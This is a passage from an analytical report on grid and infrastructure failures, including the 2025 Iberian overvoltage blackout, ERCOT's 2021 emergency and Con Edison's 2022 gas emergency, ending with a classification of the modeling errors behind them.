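Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure. They reconnected transmission lines, reduced Spain's exports and switched the direct-current link with France to a fixed flow. But these steps also raised the voltage, because reconnected lines produce reactive power and lower exports left the lines lightly loaded. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, calculates that about 35 percent of the 400-kilovolt network in central and southern Spain was out of service at 9:00, mostly because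 operators had opened lines to keep the voltage down.

The oscillations had also pulled the voltage as low as 375 kilovolts in places, so operators disconnected some reactors, which absorb reactive power. They began reconnecting the reactors at 12:22 as the voltage recovered. Staff had to switch them by hand, and by 12:32 only about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity was connected. Red Eléctrica had asked for a gas plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but the plant could not be ready before 14:00.

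### Ninety seconds

At 12:32:00 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Small plants then began to disconnect from the grid, followed by larger ones.

| Time | Event | Estimated loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants cut output or disconnect, and net demand rises | 525 |
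| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving several plants near Granada trips | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses | |

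The losses up to 12:33:18 come to just over 2,500 megawatts. This includes 317 megawatts of additional net demand, which may reflect rooftop solar panels switching off, customers using more power, or both. Because the direct-current link was in its fixed mode, it kept exporting 1,000 megawatts to France while Spain was short of power.

Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its load and Portugal all 5,900, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission system at about 04:00, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the final report.

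Under the European method for classifying incidents, Spain had no voltage violations on the day of the blackout. According to a chapter of the final report, reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), an overvoltage counts only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. The voltage was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds before it fell to zero.

### Why a rising voltage spreads

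A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces an amount that depends on its voltage, and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the power it carries. Ignoring resistance, the net amount it absorbs is roughly

Q = XP²/V² − BV²,

where P is the power flow, V is the voltage, X is the line's reactance and B measures how much reactive power it produces at a given voltage. Take a 400-kilovolt line with a reactance of 30 ohms that produces 60 megavars, the unit of reactive power. Carrying 800 megawatts, it absorbs 120 megavars and produces 60, so on balance it takes 60 from the grid. Carrying 400 megawatts, it absorbs only 30, so it now adds 30 to the grid. Halving the flow has the same effect on the balance as switching off a 90-megavar reactor.

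Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for every megawatt it produces. Albustami and Taha calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) that the 500-megawatt reduction after 12:32 therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 megavars when it tripped, and the voltage at their substation rose from 418 to 424 kilovolts.

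Each trip therefore raises the voltage both by removing a plant that was absorbing reactive power and by unloading the lines that carried its output. Suppose three plants in one area have relays that disconnect them at 425, 429 and 433 kilovolts, and losing any one of them raises the local voltage by 5 kilovolts. If the voltage drifts up to 425, the first plant trips and the voltage rises to 430. That trips the second plant, which raises the voltage to 435 and trips the third. Spanish rules required newer plants to withstand 440 kilovolts for an hour. In a model that assumes the three plants can do so, none of them trips when the voltage reaches 425.

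Planners more often study the opposite kind of collapse. When demand is high, heavily loaded lines absorb so much reactive power that the voltage sags, which increases the current and makes the lines absorb still more. Load shedding helps because it reduces the load on the lines. Rouco describes a near collapse of this type in Spain in December 2001.

In 2025 load shedding made matters worse. The loss of so many plants lowered the frequency, so relays automatically disconnected pumps and then customers, as the emergency plans specified. This unloaded the lines further and raised the voltage, which tripped more plants. The plans had no measure for a generation shortage combined with excess voltage. More spinning turbines alone would not have saved the grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain would have lost synchronism "even with significantly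 higher inertia values."

### The plants in the model and the plants on the grid

Red Eléctrica decides every day how many conventional plants must run to control the voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that it followed its usual process for April 28, "always assuming" that plants met their obligations. A unit in Andalusia that was due to run all day had become unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the operator assessed the grid's security that morning and found no need for a replacement during the day. That left ten conventional plants adjusting their reactive power in response to the voltage, few of them in the south, where most of the solar plants were (Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*).

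Those plants did not deliver what the calculation assumed. Under the rules, each conventional plant had a reference value for reactive power and was supposed to meet it at least 75 percent of the time. Several large plants fell short. The rules set no response time, and plants that missed their targets paid no penalty. Some plants seemed to be using their manufacturers' default settings, as the Optus routers had. Red Eléctrica also found that renewable plants missed their own, simpler power factor requirement in about 22 percent of cases.

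The disconnection settings were wrong too. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, well within limits, but the relay was measuring the 220-kilovolt side. A transformer can change the ratio between its two sides, but only in steps and after a delay. Red Eléctrica infers that this one was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, which made the voltage on its 220-kilovolt side too high. A model that tracks only the transmission voltage cannot predict such a trip. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that violated the applicable requirements.

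Even full compliance with the rules would have left very little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Some of Spain's older plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, so they could follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the operator was allowed to reach.

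Red Eléctrica could not directly observe some generators, most of them rooftop panels and other units below 1 megawatt, and could only infer their behavior from demand. At about 12:22, after the second oscillation, net demand rose by 845 megawatts, and Red Eléctrica attributed nearly 700 of that to small units cutting output or switching off. Data from two inverter manufacturers later showed that rooftop systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not establish why some larger plants tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings.

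Grid operators' calculations had shown the system to be N-1 secure that morning. Albustami and Taha point out that the usual software leaves out the relays inside plants, much as the studies in Ohio in 2003 had left out the relays on lines. They propose a method that calculates the voltage at every such relay in the seconds after a disturbance. On a simulated grid of 2,000 buses, it flagged every event that set off a second trip within the relays' time window. Where a relay's settings are unknown, the result is marked inconclusive rather than safe. These tests used simulated grids, and the operator in Spain would first have had to find out the relay settings.

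### Who was to blame

In June 2025, a Spanish government committee criticized Red Eléctrica for poor planning and the power companies for errors in managing voltage, according to Agence Europe's *Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Enlit, an energy news site, reports that the committee also found that some plants had disconnected in "apparently improper" ways.

Red Eléctrica published its own report a day later, arguing that conventional plants had failed to absorb the reactive power they were required to absorb, that other plants had tripped when they should have stayed connected, and that no operator plans for so many failures at once. It numbered the failures up to N-12, the notation for a grid that has lost twelve elements.

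The count of twelve is not very persuasive, since earlier items on Red Eléctrica's list caused most of the later ones. The list is still a fair description of what went wrong, and the early items, such as the faulty solar plant and the missing reactive power, were outside the operator's direct control.

The generating companies blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few conventional plants. Endesa and Iberdrola, two of the largest, commissioned Rouco and colleagues to reconstruct the state of the grid at 12:30. Rouco and colleagues estimated how much renewable generation the south could lose before the voltage became uncontrollable. At the Carmona substation near Seville, the estimated limit was 1,268 megawatts, and the three main trips removed 1,635. The limit would have been 2,758 megawatts with the plants that Red Eléctrica scheduled two days later, which included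 five gas units in Andalusia.

In another simulation, Rouco undid the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour, and the margin was 2,964 megawatts. This is weaker evidence against the operator, which had to respond to the oscillations. The study's sponsorship is another reason for caution, but the panel's own simulations support its main conclusion that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade.

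The two sides' accounts are compatible. The plants fell short of their obligations, and the operator planned as if they would meet them. If either had been different, Spain might well have kept its power. But only the operator could compare the plants' combined performance with what its model assumed, and the reactive power they supplied could be measured. The operator also had warnings on April 22 and 24, when voltages swung by tens of kilovolts within minutes. Overvoltage protection had tripped plants before, since a presentation by EPRI (2025) that draws on Red Eléctrica material from 2023 includes a count of such trips.

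Regulators share some of the responsibility. EPRI notes that rules had for years required Spanish renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but the grid did not use this capability. Red Eléctrica had proposed new rules and was waiting for approval when the blackout happened. It has since begun authorizing renewable plants to control voltage. The panel was not allowed to assign liability. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies.

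The blackout's outcome was the first of its kind, but its causes were less new. The panel found them remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe, and amended two recommendations from that inquiry. Balkan Green Energy News reports that another ENTSO-E panel has since attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

### Solar plants that misread a fault

American engineers had learned nine years earlier that many solar plants could disconnect at once for reasons missing from their models. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. Relays cleared them correctly, but after one short circuit the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power from plants the fire had not touched.

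NERC's inquiry found that about 700 megawatts had tripped because inverters measured the frequency as below 57 hertz when it was actually close to 60. An inverter can measure frequency by timing the wave, and a short circuit shifts the wave abruptly. If the shift lengthens one cycle from 16.67 milliseconds to 17.67, the inverter calculates a frequency of 56.6 hertz instead of 60. An inverter set to trip instantly below 57 hertz will then disconnect, whereas one that waits for a few more cycles will get a normal reading. Hydro-Québec's compensators had tripped in 1989 because of a similar sensitivity to distorted waves.

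Most of the other inverters stopped supplying current when the voltage dipped and resumed after it recovered. Planners' models did not include this pause, so a simulation of the same short circuit would have shown the solar plants supplying current throughout.

Solar plants continued to disconnect during faults after the frequency error was fixed. On May 9, 2021, a fault at a gas plant near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of about 1,100 megawatts of solar power, some of it from plants up to 200 miles away. On June 4, 2022, after another fault near Odessa, the grid lost about 2,500 megawatts from solar and conventional plants, of which about 1,700 megawatts was solar. Inverters tripped because of high voltage, high current and sudden shifts in the voltage wave, among other causes, and some plants tripped for the same reasons in both years.

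The models that plant owners had submitted to ERCOT did not reproduce these losses. This is partly because simulations of a whole grid usually treat the voltage as a smooth wave, equal on all three phases, and track its average size over time. They can miss a spike on one phase that lasts a few thousandths of a second, which a relay inside an inverter may react to. Engineers can simulate the wave itself, but this takes far more computing and requires the manufacturer's actual control code and settings, because a generic model with textbook settings does not represent the owner's plant.

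NERC issued alerts in 2017 and 2018 that asked owners to correct their inverters' settings and to supply models that included the pause. Models were still poor in June 2024, when NERC issued an alert on their quality. In May 2025, a few weeks after the Iberian blackout, it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, which listed essential actions for the performance and modeling of inverter-based plants.

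### Data centers that leave together

Large customers can disconnect too. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand without any utility cutting them off. The voltage dipped six times in about 80 seconds because automatic equipment kept trying to put the faulty line back into service. According to NERC's review, many data centers had backup systems that counted the dips. After three dips in a minute, these systems switched the data centers to their own power supply, where they stayed until someone reconnected them to the grid by hand.

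In a conventional demand model, the load's response depends on the depth and duration of each dip. None of the six dips was long, so in such a model the load would have come back each time. The actual equipment also counted dips, which the model leaves out and which an engineer would not have discovered by testing the equipment with a single dip.

On July 22, 2026, the same area had a much larger event, which Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls the largest load transfer in PJM's history. A conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. Relays cleared the fault within two or three cycles on each attempt to reconnect the line. During these attempts, 2,970 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect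 about a minute later. The net drop was about 3,800 megawatts, or 22 percent of demand in the utility Dominion's area.

That second loss followed the same mechanism as the Iberian blackout, except that customers disconnected instead of power plants, and this time the disconnections stopped. A nearby generator responded by absorbing 266 megavars, protection switched off capacitors that were supporting the voltage, and operators connected two reactors. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, and the data centers returned within 30 minutes. Virginia's generators responded automatically, which several of Spain's had not done. PJM also belongs to a much larger grid than Iberia's, so the surplus power was easier to absorb.

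Texas has had similar losses. Gravois (2026), in *ERCOT Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements (Proposed)*, lists cases since 2023 in which large customers disconnected after a fault, including industrial sites whose motors run on electronic drives. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but losing this much demand at once is fairly new to them.

In 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert on large computing loads too. NERC warned that data centers can behave differently from traditional customers and questioned whether utilities were ready for them, according to the radio station Cat Country 106.3. NERC is also writing standards, which FERC has ordered it to file by December 31, 2026. Wharton expects the first to make planners set requirements for the data they collect, including when a data center will trip and how it recovers. Those standards will not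 require data centers to stay connected through a dip, but NERC's working group has drafted a minimum requirement for that, which Wharton expects to become part of a standard in 2027.

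## What operators did when their models no longer fitted

In many large blackouts, operators had no time to act or did not know that they needed to. Hydro-Québec's operators had about 90 seconds in 1989, and FirstEnergy's had an hour in 2003 but no working alarms. On the first night of the 2021 Texas blackouts, ERCOT's operators had some time and a reliable measurement, and they kept the grid from collapsing. They mostly followed a written emergency plan, but the storm soon went beyond what the plan had prepared them for.

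### Forty minutes in Texas

From about 10 p.m. on February 14, frozen power plants began to fail faster, and Texas lost another 6,000 megawatts of generation in three hours. According to FERC and NERC, ERCOT responded under an emergency plan with three levels, which depended mainly on how much reserve remained to cover a sudden loss. ERCOT declared the first at 12:15 a.m., after reserves fell below 2,300 megawatts, and the second at 1:07, after the frequency had been below 59.91 hertz for more than seven minutes. At both levels it called on customers who had agreed in advance to cut their demand. At 1:20, with reserves below 1,430 megawatts, it declared the third level and ordered load shedding.

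| Time (a.m.) | Event | Frequency (Hz) | Total cuts ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | First order | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:26 | Frequency briefly recovers | 60.001 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | Second order | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | Third order | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:51 | Timers start at power plants | Below 59.4 | 5,000 |
| 1:54 | Lowest point | 59.304 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | Fourth order, then timers stop | 59.306, rising to 59.401 | 8,500 |
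| 2:00 | Fifth order | Rising | 10,500 |
| 2:02 | Frequency back to normal | Above 60 | 10,500 |

ERCOT's rules allowed relays to disconnect a power plant once the frequency had spent nine minutes at or below 59.4 hertz. The frequency stayed in that range for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the whole grid. ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, told Congress in *Response to Post-Hearing Questions* (2021) that such a blackout would probably have lasted from several days to several weeks.

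The speed at which frequency changes depends on the gap between supply and demand and on the energy stored in spinning machines:

df/dt = f₀ΔP / 2E.

Here f₀ is the normal frequency of 60 hertz, ΔP is supply minus demand in gigawatts, and E is the stored energy in gigawatt-seconds. ERCOT's E ranged from 254 to 349 during the emergency, so 300 is a reasonable round figure. At 1:18 a plant producing 133 megawatts failed. The formula gives an initial fall in frequency of 60 × 0.133 ÷ 600, or about 0.013 hertz per second. Over the next nine seconds the actual fall averaged about a quarter of that, because motors draw less power as they slow down and the remaining plants could still raise their output a little.

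Between 1:44 and 1:49, plants producing 1,712 megawatts failed, and the frequency fell by 0.31 hertz. That rate, about 0.001 hertz per second, corresponds to an average gap of about 10 megawatts between supply and demand. Slowing motors and the first power cuts offset nearly all of the lost generation, so the frequency fell slowly enough for people to respond. If 17,000 megawatts had been lost at once, the frequency would have fallen by 1.7 hertz per second. It would have reached 57.5 hertz, where plants may disconnect without delay, in little more than a second.

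Automatic load shedding begins at 59.3 hertz, and the frequency stopped falling at 59.304. The grid spent more than four minutes at a frequency low enough to start the plants' timers but slightly too high to trigger the automatic system, although a few relays disconnected 276 megawatts of demand. Magness doubted that the automatic system would have prevented a collapse. It covered about 25 percent of demand, or roughly 15,400 megawatts then, which is less than the 17,000 megawatts of generation that the plants' relays could have disconnected. FERC and NERC add that such large automatic cuts might have raised the voltage or frequency too far and tripped more plants.

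The operators' orders took time to work. Just before the fourth order, ERCOT had asked for 5,000 megawatts of cuts, but demand had fallen by only about 2,700 megawatts since 1:20. Once all the cuts took effect, the frequency overshot to 60.094 hertz, and by 2:30 ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect 1,500 megawatts. The operators gave no new order between 1:20 and 1:45, although by 1:45 the frequency had been falling for about ten minutes. A larger cut at 1:45 might have kept it above 59.4 hertz.

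### Where the emergency plan ran out

The alerts, the calls on willing customers and the load shedding were all established procedure, but utilities had designed their load-shedding plans for much smaller amounts than the 20,000 megawatts ERCOT had ordered by that evening. ERCOT had also cancelled its winter load-shedding drills in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its only training session that year was on restarting the grid after a blackout.

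The plans assumed that utilities would rotate the power cuts, but this worked badly around Houston. The *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021), a list of incidents that companies reported to the US Department of Energy, shows that load shedding in Harris County began at 1:20 a.m. on February 15, affected 1.39 million customers and ended just after midnight on February 18.

To find more demand to cut, utilities improvised by disconnecting some of the circuits they were holding back for automatic load shedding, the grid's last defense. The rules allowed this, but utilities were supposed to minimize it because each circuit already off left less demand to shed if the frequency dropped again.

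### The load that nobody shed in Ohio

Around Cleveland and Akron in 2003, nobody used a much smaller remedy, which was to cut 1,500 megawatts of demand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force simulated the grid just before the Sammis–Star line failed at 16:05:57 and found that this cut could have averted the wider blackout. It would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8 to 95.9 percent of normal and reduced the load on the line from 120 to 101 percent of its rating.

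The estimate holds only if the cuts were made in the Cleveland–Akron area, where 1,500 megawatts was roughly a fifth of demand, and took effect before Sammis–Star failed. The amount needed was growing quickly as other lines failed, so a smaller cut would have been enough earlier. Changing the output of power plants alone would not have relieved the overloads.

FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect serious trouble at about 15:42, which left them 24 minutes to act. In Texas, ERCOT's operators obtained larger cuts in load in less time, but they had known for hours that they might need them. FirstEnergy's operators would have had to black out a fifth of the area while still working out which of their lines were in service. They had learned on the job, had never faced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for emergencies. NERC had certified them, but its certification covered little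 about emergencies. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding that could have made the cuts for them.

Inexperience does not always prevent operators from acting. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Investigation of Louisville Gas and Electric Company and Kentucky Utilities Company* (2023) notes that the two utilities had never ordered load shedding in an energy emergency before Winter Storm Elliott, when they cut off 54,637 customers. By contrast, the operator who disconnected customers around Boise in July 1996 had seen a blackout spread from nearly the same conditions the day before.

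### New York's gas on Christmas Eve

Elliott also brought New York City close to losing its gas heating. Con Edison supplies gas to about 1.1 million customers in parts of the city and Westchester County. It plans for a 0°F day and had contracted for more gas and pipeline capacity than its customers needed on December 24, 2022, when the temperature averaged 15°F. But the contracts could not guarantee that the gas would arrive. The storm had cut production and disrupted equipment far upstream, and some power plants had probably taken more gas from the pipelines than they had scheduled.

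According to the joint federal report on Elliott, which the Kentucky Public Service Commission attached to its order, the average pressure at the stations where Con Edison receives gas fell from 806 pounds per square inch at the start of December 23 to 441 at 2 p.m. the next day. At noon on the 24th, the operators of the five pipelines serving the city told Con Edison that they had used up their stored gas and that pressure would not recover until demand fell.

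Con Edison had a written plan with 11 steps, which began with finding more gas and ended with cutting off homes and businesses that had paid for guaranteed service. It had already cut off customers with interruptible contracts and started using compressed gas when it declared an emergency at 1:26 p.m. It then brought in its own liquefied natural gas, soon at the maximum rate, and ordered plants that make electricity and steam to stop burning gas. At 6:30 p.m. it took step 7, asking the public to use less gas. The pressure recovered before Con Edison had to cut off the remaining customers.

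The liquefied gas was especially useful because it did not have to come through the failing pipelines. The weather also helped, as Christmas Day was slightly warmer than forecast, according to a Con Edison spokesperson quoted in *FERC outlines ‘catastrophic’ gas, grid threats* (Willson, 2023). NERC's president, Jim Robb, told reporters it was "highly likely" that New York City would have lost gas service without the warmer weather, according to the news site World Energy. The American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, rightly calls the contingency plans successful, but nobody has shown that they would have worked through another day as cold as the 24th.

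Restoring gas is much slower than restoring electricity because workers have to relight appliances building by building. Restoring service after an outage affecting even 130,000 customers could have taken five to seven weeks. In 2011, New Mexico Gas Company faced a similar fall in pressure around Albuquerque and cut off several rural communities, which allowed the rest of its system to recover.

### Interventions that did harm

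Operators can also make an emergency worse. In Spain in 2025, they damped the oscillations by following an agreed procedure that also raised the voltage. In Texas, the power cuts that saved the grid also disconnected gas facilities that supplied power plants. In both cases the action worked as intended but caused harm in a way the procedure did not cover.

Other interventions are harder to judge. During the Texas emergency, the state's utility commission set the wholesale price of electricity at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. ERCOT kept the price there after load shedding ended, to encourage generators to stay available and large industrial customers to stay offline. Magness defended the policy as a precaution against another shortage, but a congressman questioning him cited independent market monitors who believed that the commission had overcharged Texans by billions of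 dollars.

A second control room can stop a risky improvisation. On the evening of February 16, 2021, MISO asked neighboring operators to let it raise a limit on transfers to its southern region from 3,000 to 3,700 megawatts. The neighbors studied the request and refused within 20 minutes, because the extra flow could have overloaded their lines. MISO then shed 700 megawatts of load.

These cases cannot show how often operators succeed, because investigators write long reports about blackouts and major near misses but much less about an operator who notices a bad reading and corrects it. Even large near misses can stay hidden. The public learned of Con Edison's emergency only when federal officials described it nine months later. In 2024, control rooms lost important tools 42 times without any customer losing power. This suggests that operators often recover without attracting notice, though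 many of those grids may not have been in danger.

### What a backup controller would need

ERCOT's operators succeeded even though the winter forecast had been badly wrong, because they did not need it to know what to do. A falling frequency shows that demand exceeds supply, whether the cause is a frozen pipe or a gas shortage, and cutting demand raises the frequency. Con Edison's gas pressure readings were useful in the same way. A backup controller could rely on such measurements without needing a model of the original failure.

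Engineers could have written much of the response in Texas as a rule. A controller that cut another 2,000 megawatts of demand whenever the frequency had stayed below 59.7 hertz for a minute would have acted two or three minutes before ERCOT's third order on February 15. It would have needed to keep track of cuts that utilities had not yet carried out, or it would have ordered too many. In Ohio, a scheme that cut demand when the voltage fell too low might have worked without anyone knowing which lines had failed.

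Such a controller needs measurements that keep working during the emergency. ERCOT later found that some companies had been slow to update the reserve figures for their plants, on which its emergency levels depended. On the afternoon of February 15, a control center in Travis County, which includes Austin, lost all ability to monitor or control the grid for more than two and a half hours.

The controller also needs a way to carry out its decisions. In Texas, utilities carry out ERCOT's orders, so the controller would need access to their switches and authority to use them. Software that carries out such orders can also fail. During Elliott, a tool that Duke Energy used to rotate outages in the Carolinas broke down, and staff had to restore power by hand. Duke had told customers to expect outages of 30 to 60 minutes, but they lasted three to ten hours.

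The right action also depends on the type of emergency. Cutting demand helped in Texas and would have helped in Ohio, but automatic load shedding in Spain raised a voltage that was already too high. A controller that monitored only frequency would have had the same effect. To avoid this, it would also need to check the voltage before acting and have another remedy, such as switching on shunt reactors.

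After the storms of January 2025, Robb, quoted by FERC (2025), argued that "it's important to codify what works." Codifying is easiest for actions with clear thresholds, like most of ERCOT's and Con Edison's, and harder when operators have to weigh harm to different groups of people. At 4:17 a.m. on February 15, 2021, MISO's procedures allowed it to relieve its congested lines by cutting transfers that were supplying SPP and ERCOT. Its operators knew that both were in trouble, so they waited until 7:30 while PJM eased the congestion by taking some wind farms offline. Nothing in a specification that covered only MISO's own lines would have made a controller wait.

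## What the models missed, by kind of error

The failures from Quebec to Spain had very different triggers, but the models involved were wrong in fairly few ways. Each kind of error affects a particular part of a model-based guarantee, and better proofs would have corrected only a few of them.

### Eight kinds of error

| Kind | What went wrong | Part of a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| State | Operators or software relied on a false or outdated picture of the system. | Sensor inputs |
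| Cause | The model left out a physical process that drove the failure. | World model |
| Boundary | The model stopped short of a neighboring network or industry that affected the outcome. | World model |
| Component | A device or program behaved differently from its description in the model. | World model |
| Independence | Planners treated failures with a shared cause as separate. | World model, or a specification that covers only single losses |
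| Range | The model allowed too narrow a range of weather, demand or other inputs. | World model |
| Recovery | The plan relied on a backup, repair or emergency measure that did not work or did harm. | World model and specification |
| Rules | People did not follow a known rule or formal recommendation. | Compliance, outside the proof |

Most failures involved several of these errors. The last column of the next table shows how well the main missing condition was known before the failure. "Specialists" means some engineers, manufacturers or neighboring utilities knew of it, and "none found" means nobody appears to have known.

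| Case | State | Cause | Boundary | Component | Independence | Range | Recovery | Rules | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro-Québec, 1989 | | ● | | ● | ● | | | | Specialists |
| Northeast, 2003 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | Official report |
| Arizona–California, 2011 | ● | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | Specialists |
| Solar plants, Blue Cut fire, 2016 | | | | ● | ● | | | | None found |
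| Texas, 2021 | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | Official report |
| Solar plants, Odessa, 2021–22 | | | | ● | ● | | | ● | Official report |
| Facebook, 2021 | | | | ● | ● | | ● | | None found |
| Rogers, 2022 | | | | ● | ● | | ● | | Specialists |
| Winter Storm Elliott, 2022 | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | Official report |
| Optus, 2023 | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | Specialists |
| Virginia data centers, 2024 | | | | ● | ● | | | | Specialists |
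| Iberia, 2025 | ● | | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | Official report |
| AWS, 2025 | ● | | | ● | ● | | ● | | None found |

Some of the marks are debatable. For example, Texas has a mark under independence because ERCOT's worst scenario left out low wind, even though ERCOT did study total outages.

Only two of the 13 cases involved a physical cause missing from the model (the harmonics in Quebec and the trees in Ohio), which supports Dalrymple's view that the physics of grids is well understood. But every case involved a component that behaved differently from its description, and in at least ten, automatic protection or control software made the failure worse by following its settings or code. Twelve of the 13 also involved a mistaken assumption of independence. Misdescribed components and mistaken assumptions of independence often occur together because networks contain many copies of the same device,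 so an engineer who misdescribes one inverter may have misdescribed thousands.

### What a faultless verifier would have changed

None of the eight kinds of error is a mistake in checking a model against a specification. If each operator had run an error-free verifier on the model, data and specification it already used, the clearest change would have been at Facebook, where a bug in the checking tool let through the command that caused the outage. In Texas, a verifier that checked every combination of ERCOT's own figures would have warned of a shortage, but a far smaller one than the storm caused.

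Under a more generous test, the verifier could also examine software and configurations that the operator had but never modeled. It could then have caught the filter deletion at Rogers, the race condition at AWS and the similar flaw that froze FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. FirstEnergy's operators would still have had to act on the alarms.

That makes four cases out of 13, plus a partial warning in Texas. All four involve software or network configuration, where engineers can inspect the modeled system itself line by line. In the other eight, a perfect verifier would mostly have confirmed what the existing tools already indicated. Imperial's software even gave the right warning in 2011, but the operator did not have the display open.

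### Who already knew

In ten of the 13 cases, somebody knew beforehand about the main condition missing from the model, but that knowledge was not used. An official report had described the condition in five of those ten cases.

The Iberian blackout belongs in the second group, even though ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind, because overvoltage had disconnected Spanish power plants on a large scale four years earlier. In July 2021, the loss of two lines in southeastern France led Spain's grid to separate from the rest of Europe's. EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), citing ENTSO-E's report on that event, notes that Spain lost 2.6 gigawatts of generation, about 1 gigawatt of it because of overvoltage. The grid did not collapse, so the event was a precedent only for the overvoltage disconnections.

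Cisco knew the default limits on Optus's routers, and the makers of backup systems for data centers presumably knew that their equipment counted voltage dips, but neither fact was in the model of anyone who ran the network as a whole. Modelers needed to collect these facts from other companies. In Texas the facts were public, but plant owners lacked a reason to spend money acting on them.

Hindsight somewhat exaggerates the pattern. After a failure, investigators search for precedents for it, and they can usually find one in an industry with decades of incident reports. The same reports contain many warnings about events that never happened. This objection is weaker for Texas and Odessa, where official bodies had asked for specific repairs or changes to settings and many owners had not made them.

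The three cases without known precedents are harder to dismiss. Two were software defects, which a verifier might have found. During the Blue Cut fire, inverters misread the frequency during a short circuit, which engineers could have discovered by testing an inverter with a realistically distorted wave.

### How earlier inquiries sorted blackouts

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force compared the 2003 blackout with seven disturbances between 1965 and 1999. It listed eight factors that the blackout shared with some of them. Five resemble the kinds of error above:

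- contact between lines and trees
- overestimates of the reactive power that generators would supply
- operators' inability to see the whole system
- poor coordination of protection relays
- a lack of automatic "safety nets," such as load shedding.

The other three were operation outside safe limits, poor communication and inadequate training. The Task Force's list therefore gives people a larger role than a classification built around models does. The only three new causes the Task Force found in 2003 were poor visibility between regions, the failure of a utility's control system, and the lack of an adequate backup for that system.

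Emergency measures also failed in some of the older cases. In December 1982, wind brought down transmission towers on the West Coast, and a backup scheme for splitting the grid failed because its relays were not set for the power flows that occurred. In August 1996, a safety net in the West was out of service. The Task Force estimated that, if working, it would have reduced the loss of load from 28,000 megawatts to less than 7,200.

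Before 2003, investigators had recommended that utilities test generators' reactive power limits in the field and monitor which generators failed to meet them. Red Eléctrica assumed in 2025 that plants would meet their obligations, and several did not. The same kind of monitoring would have exposed the gap between assumed and actual performance, even though the American cases involved too little reactive power and the Spanish one too much. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) also separates protection settings that broke the rules from settings that were "not aligned with system needs," and better compliance would fix only the first kind.

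### A selected sample

The 13 cases are atypical power failures. They are well documented because they were large or surprising, and they illustrate problems with models. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) lists the 15 largest blackouts reported to NERC from 1984 to 2006. Hurricanes, ice or other storms caused ten of them, and only five involved a cascade. A hurricane that knocks down local lines does not usually reveal an error in a grid model, so a list of cases chosen to show modeling errors will omit most such events.

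The sample also leaves out errors that did no harm. Control rooms often lose important tools without any customer losing power, and nobody counts the wrong relay settings that no disturbance has yet exposed. Without a full count of harmless errors, we cannot calculate how likely a given kind of error is to cause a blackout. Component errors appear in every row of the table partly because investigators examine many components after a large failure.

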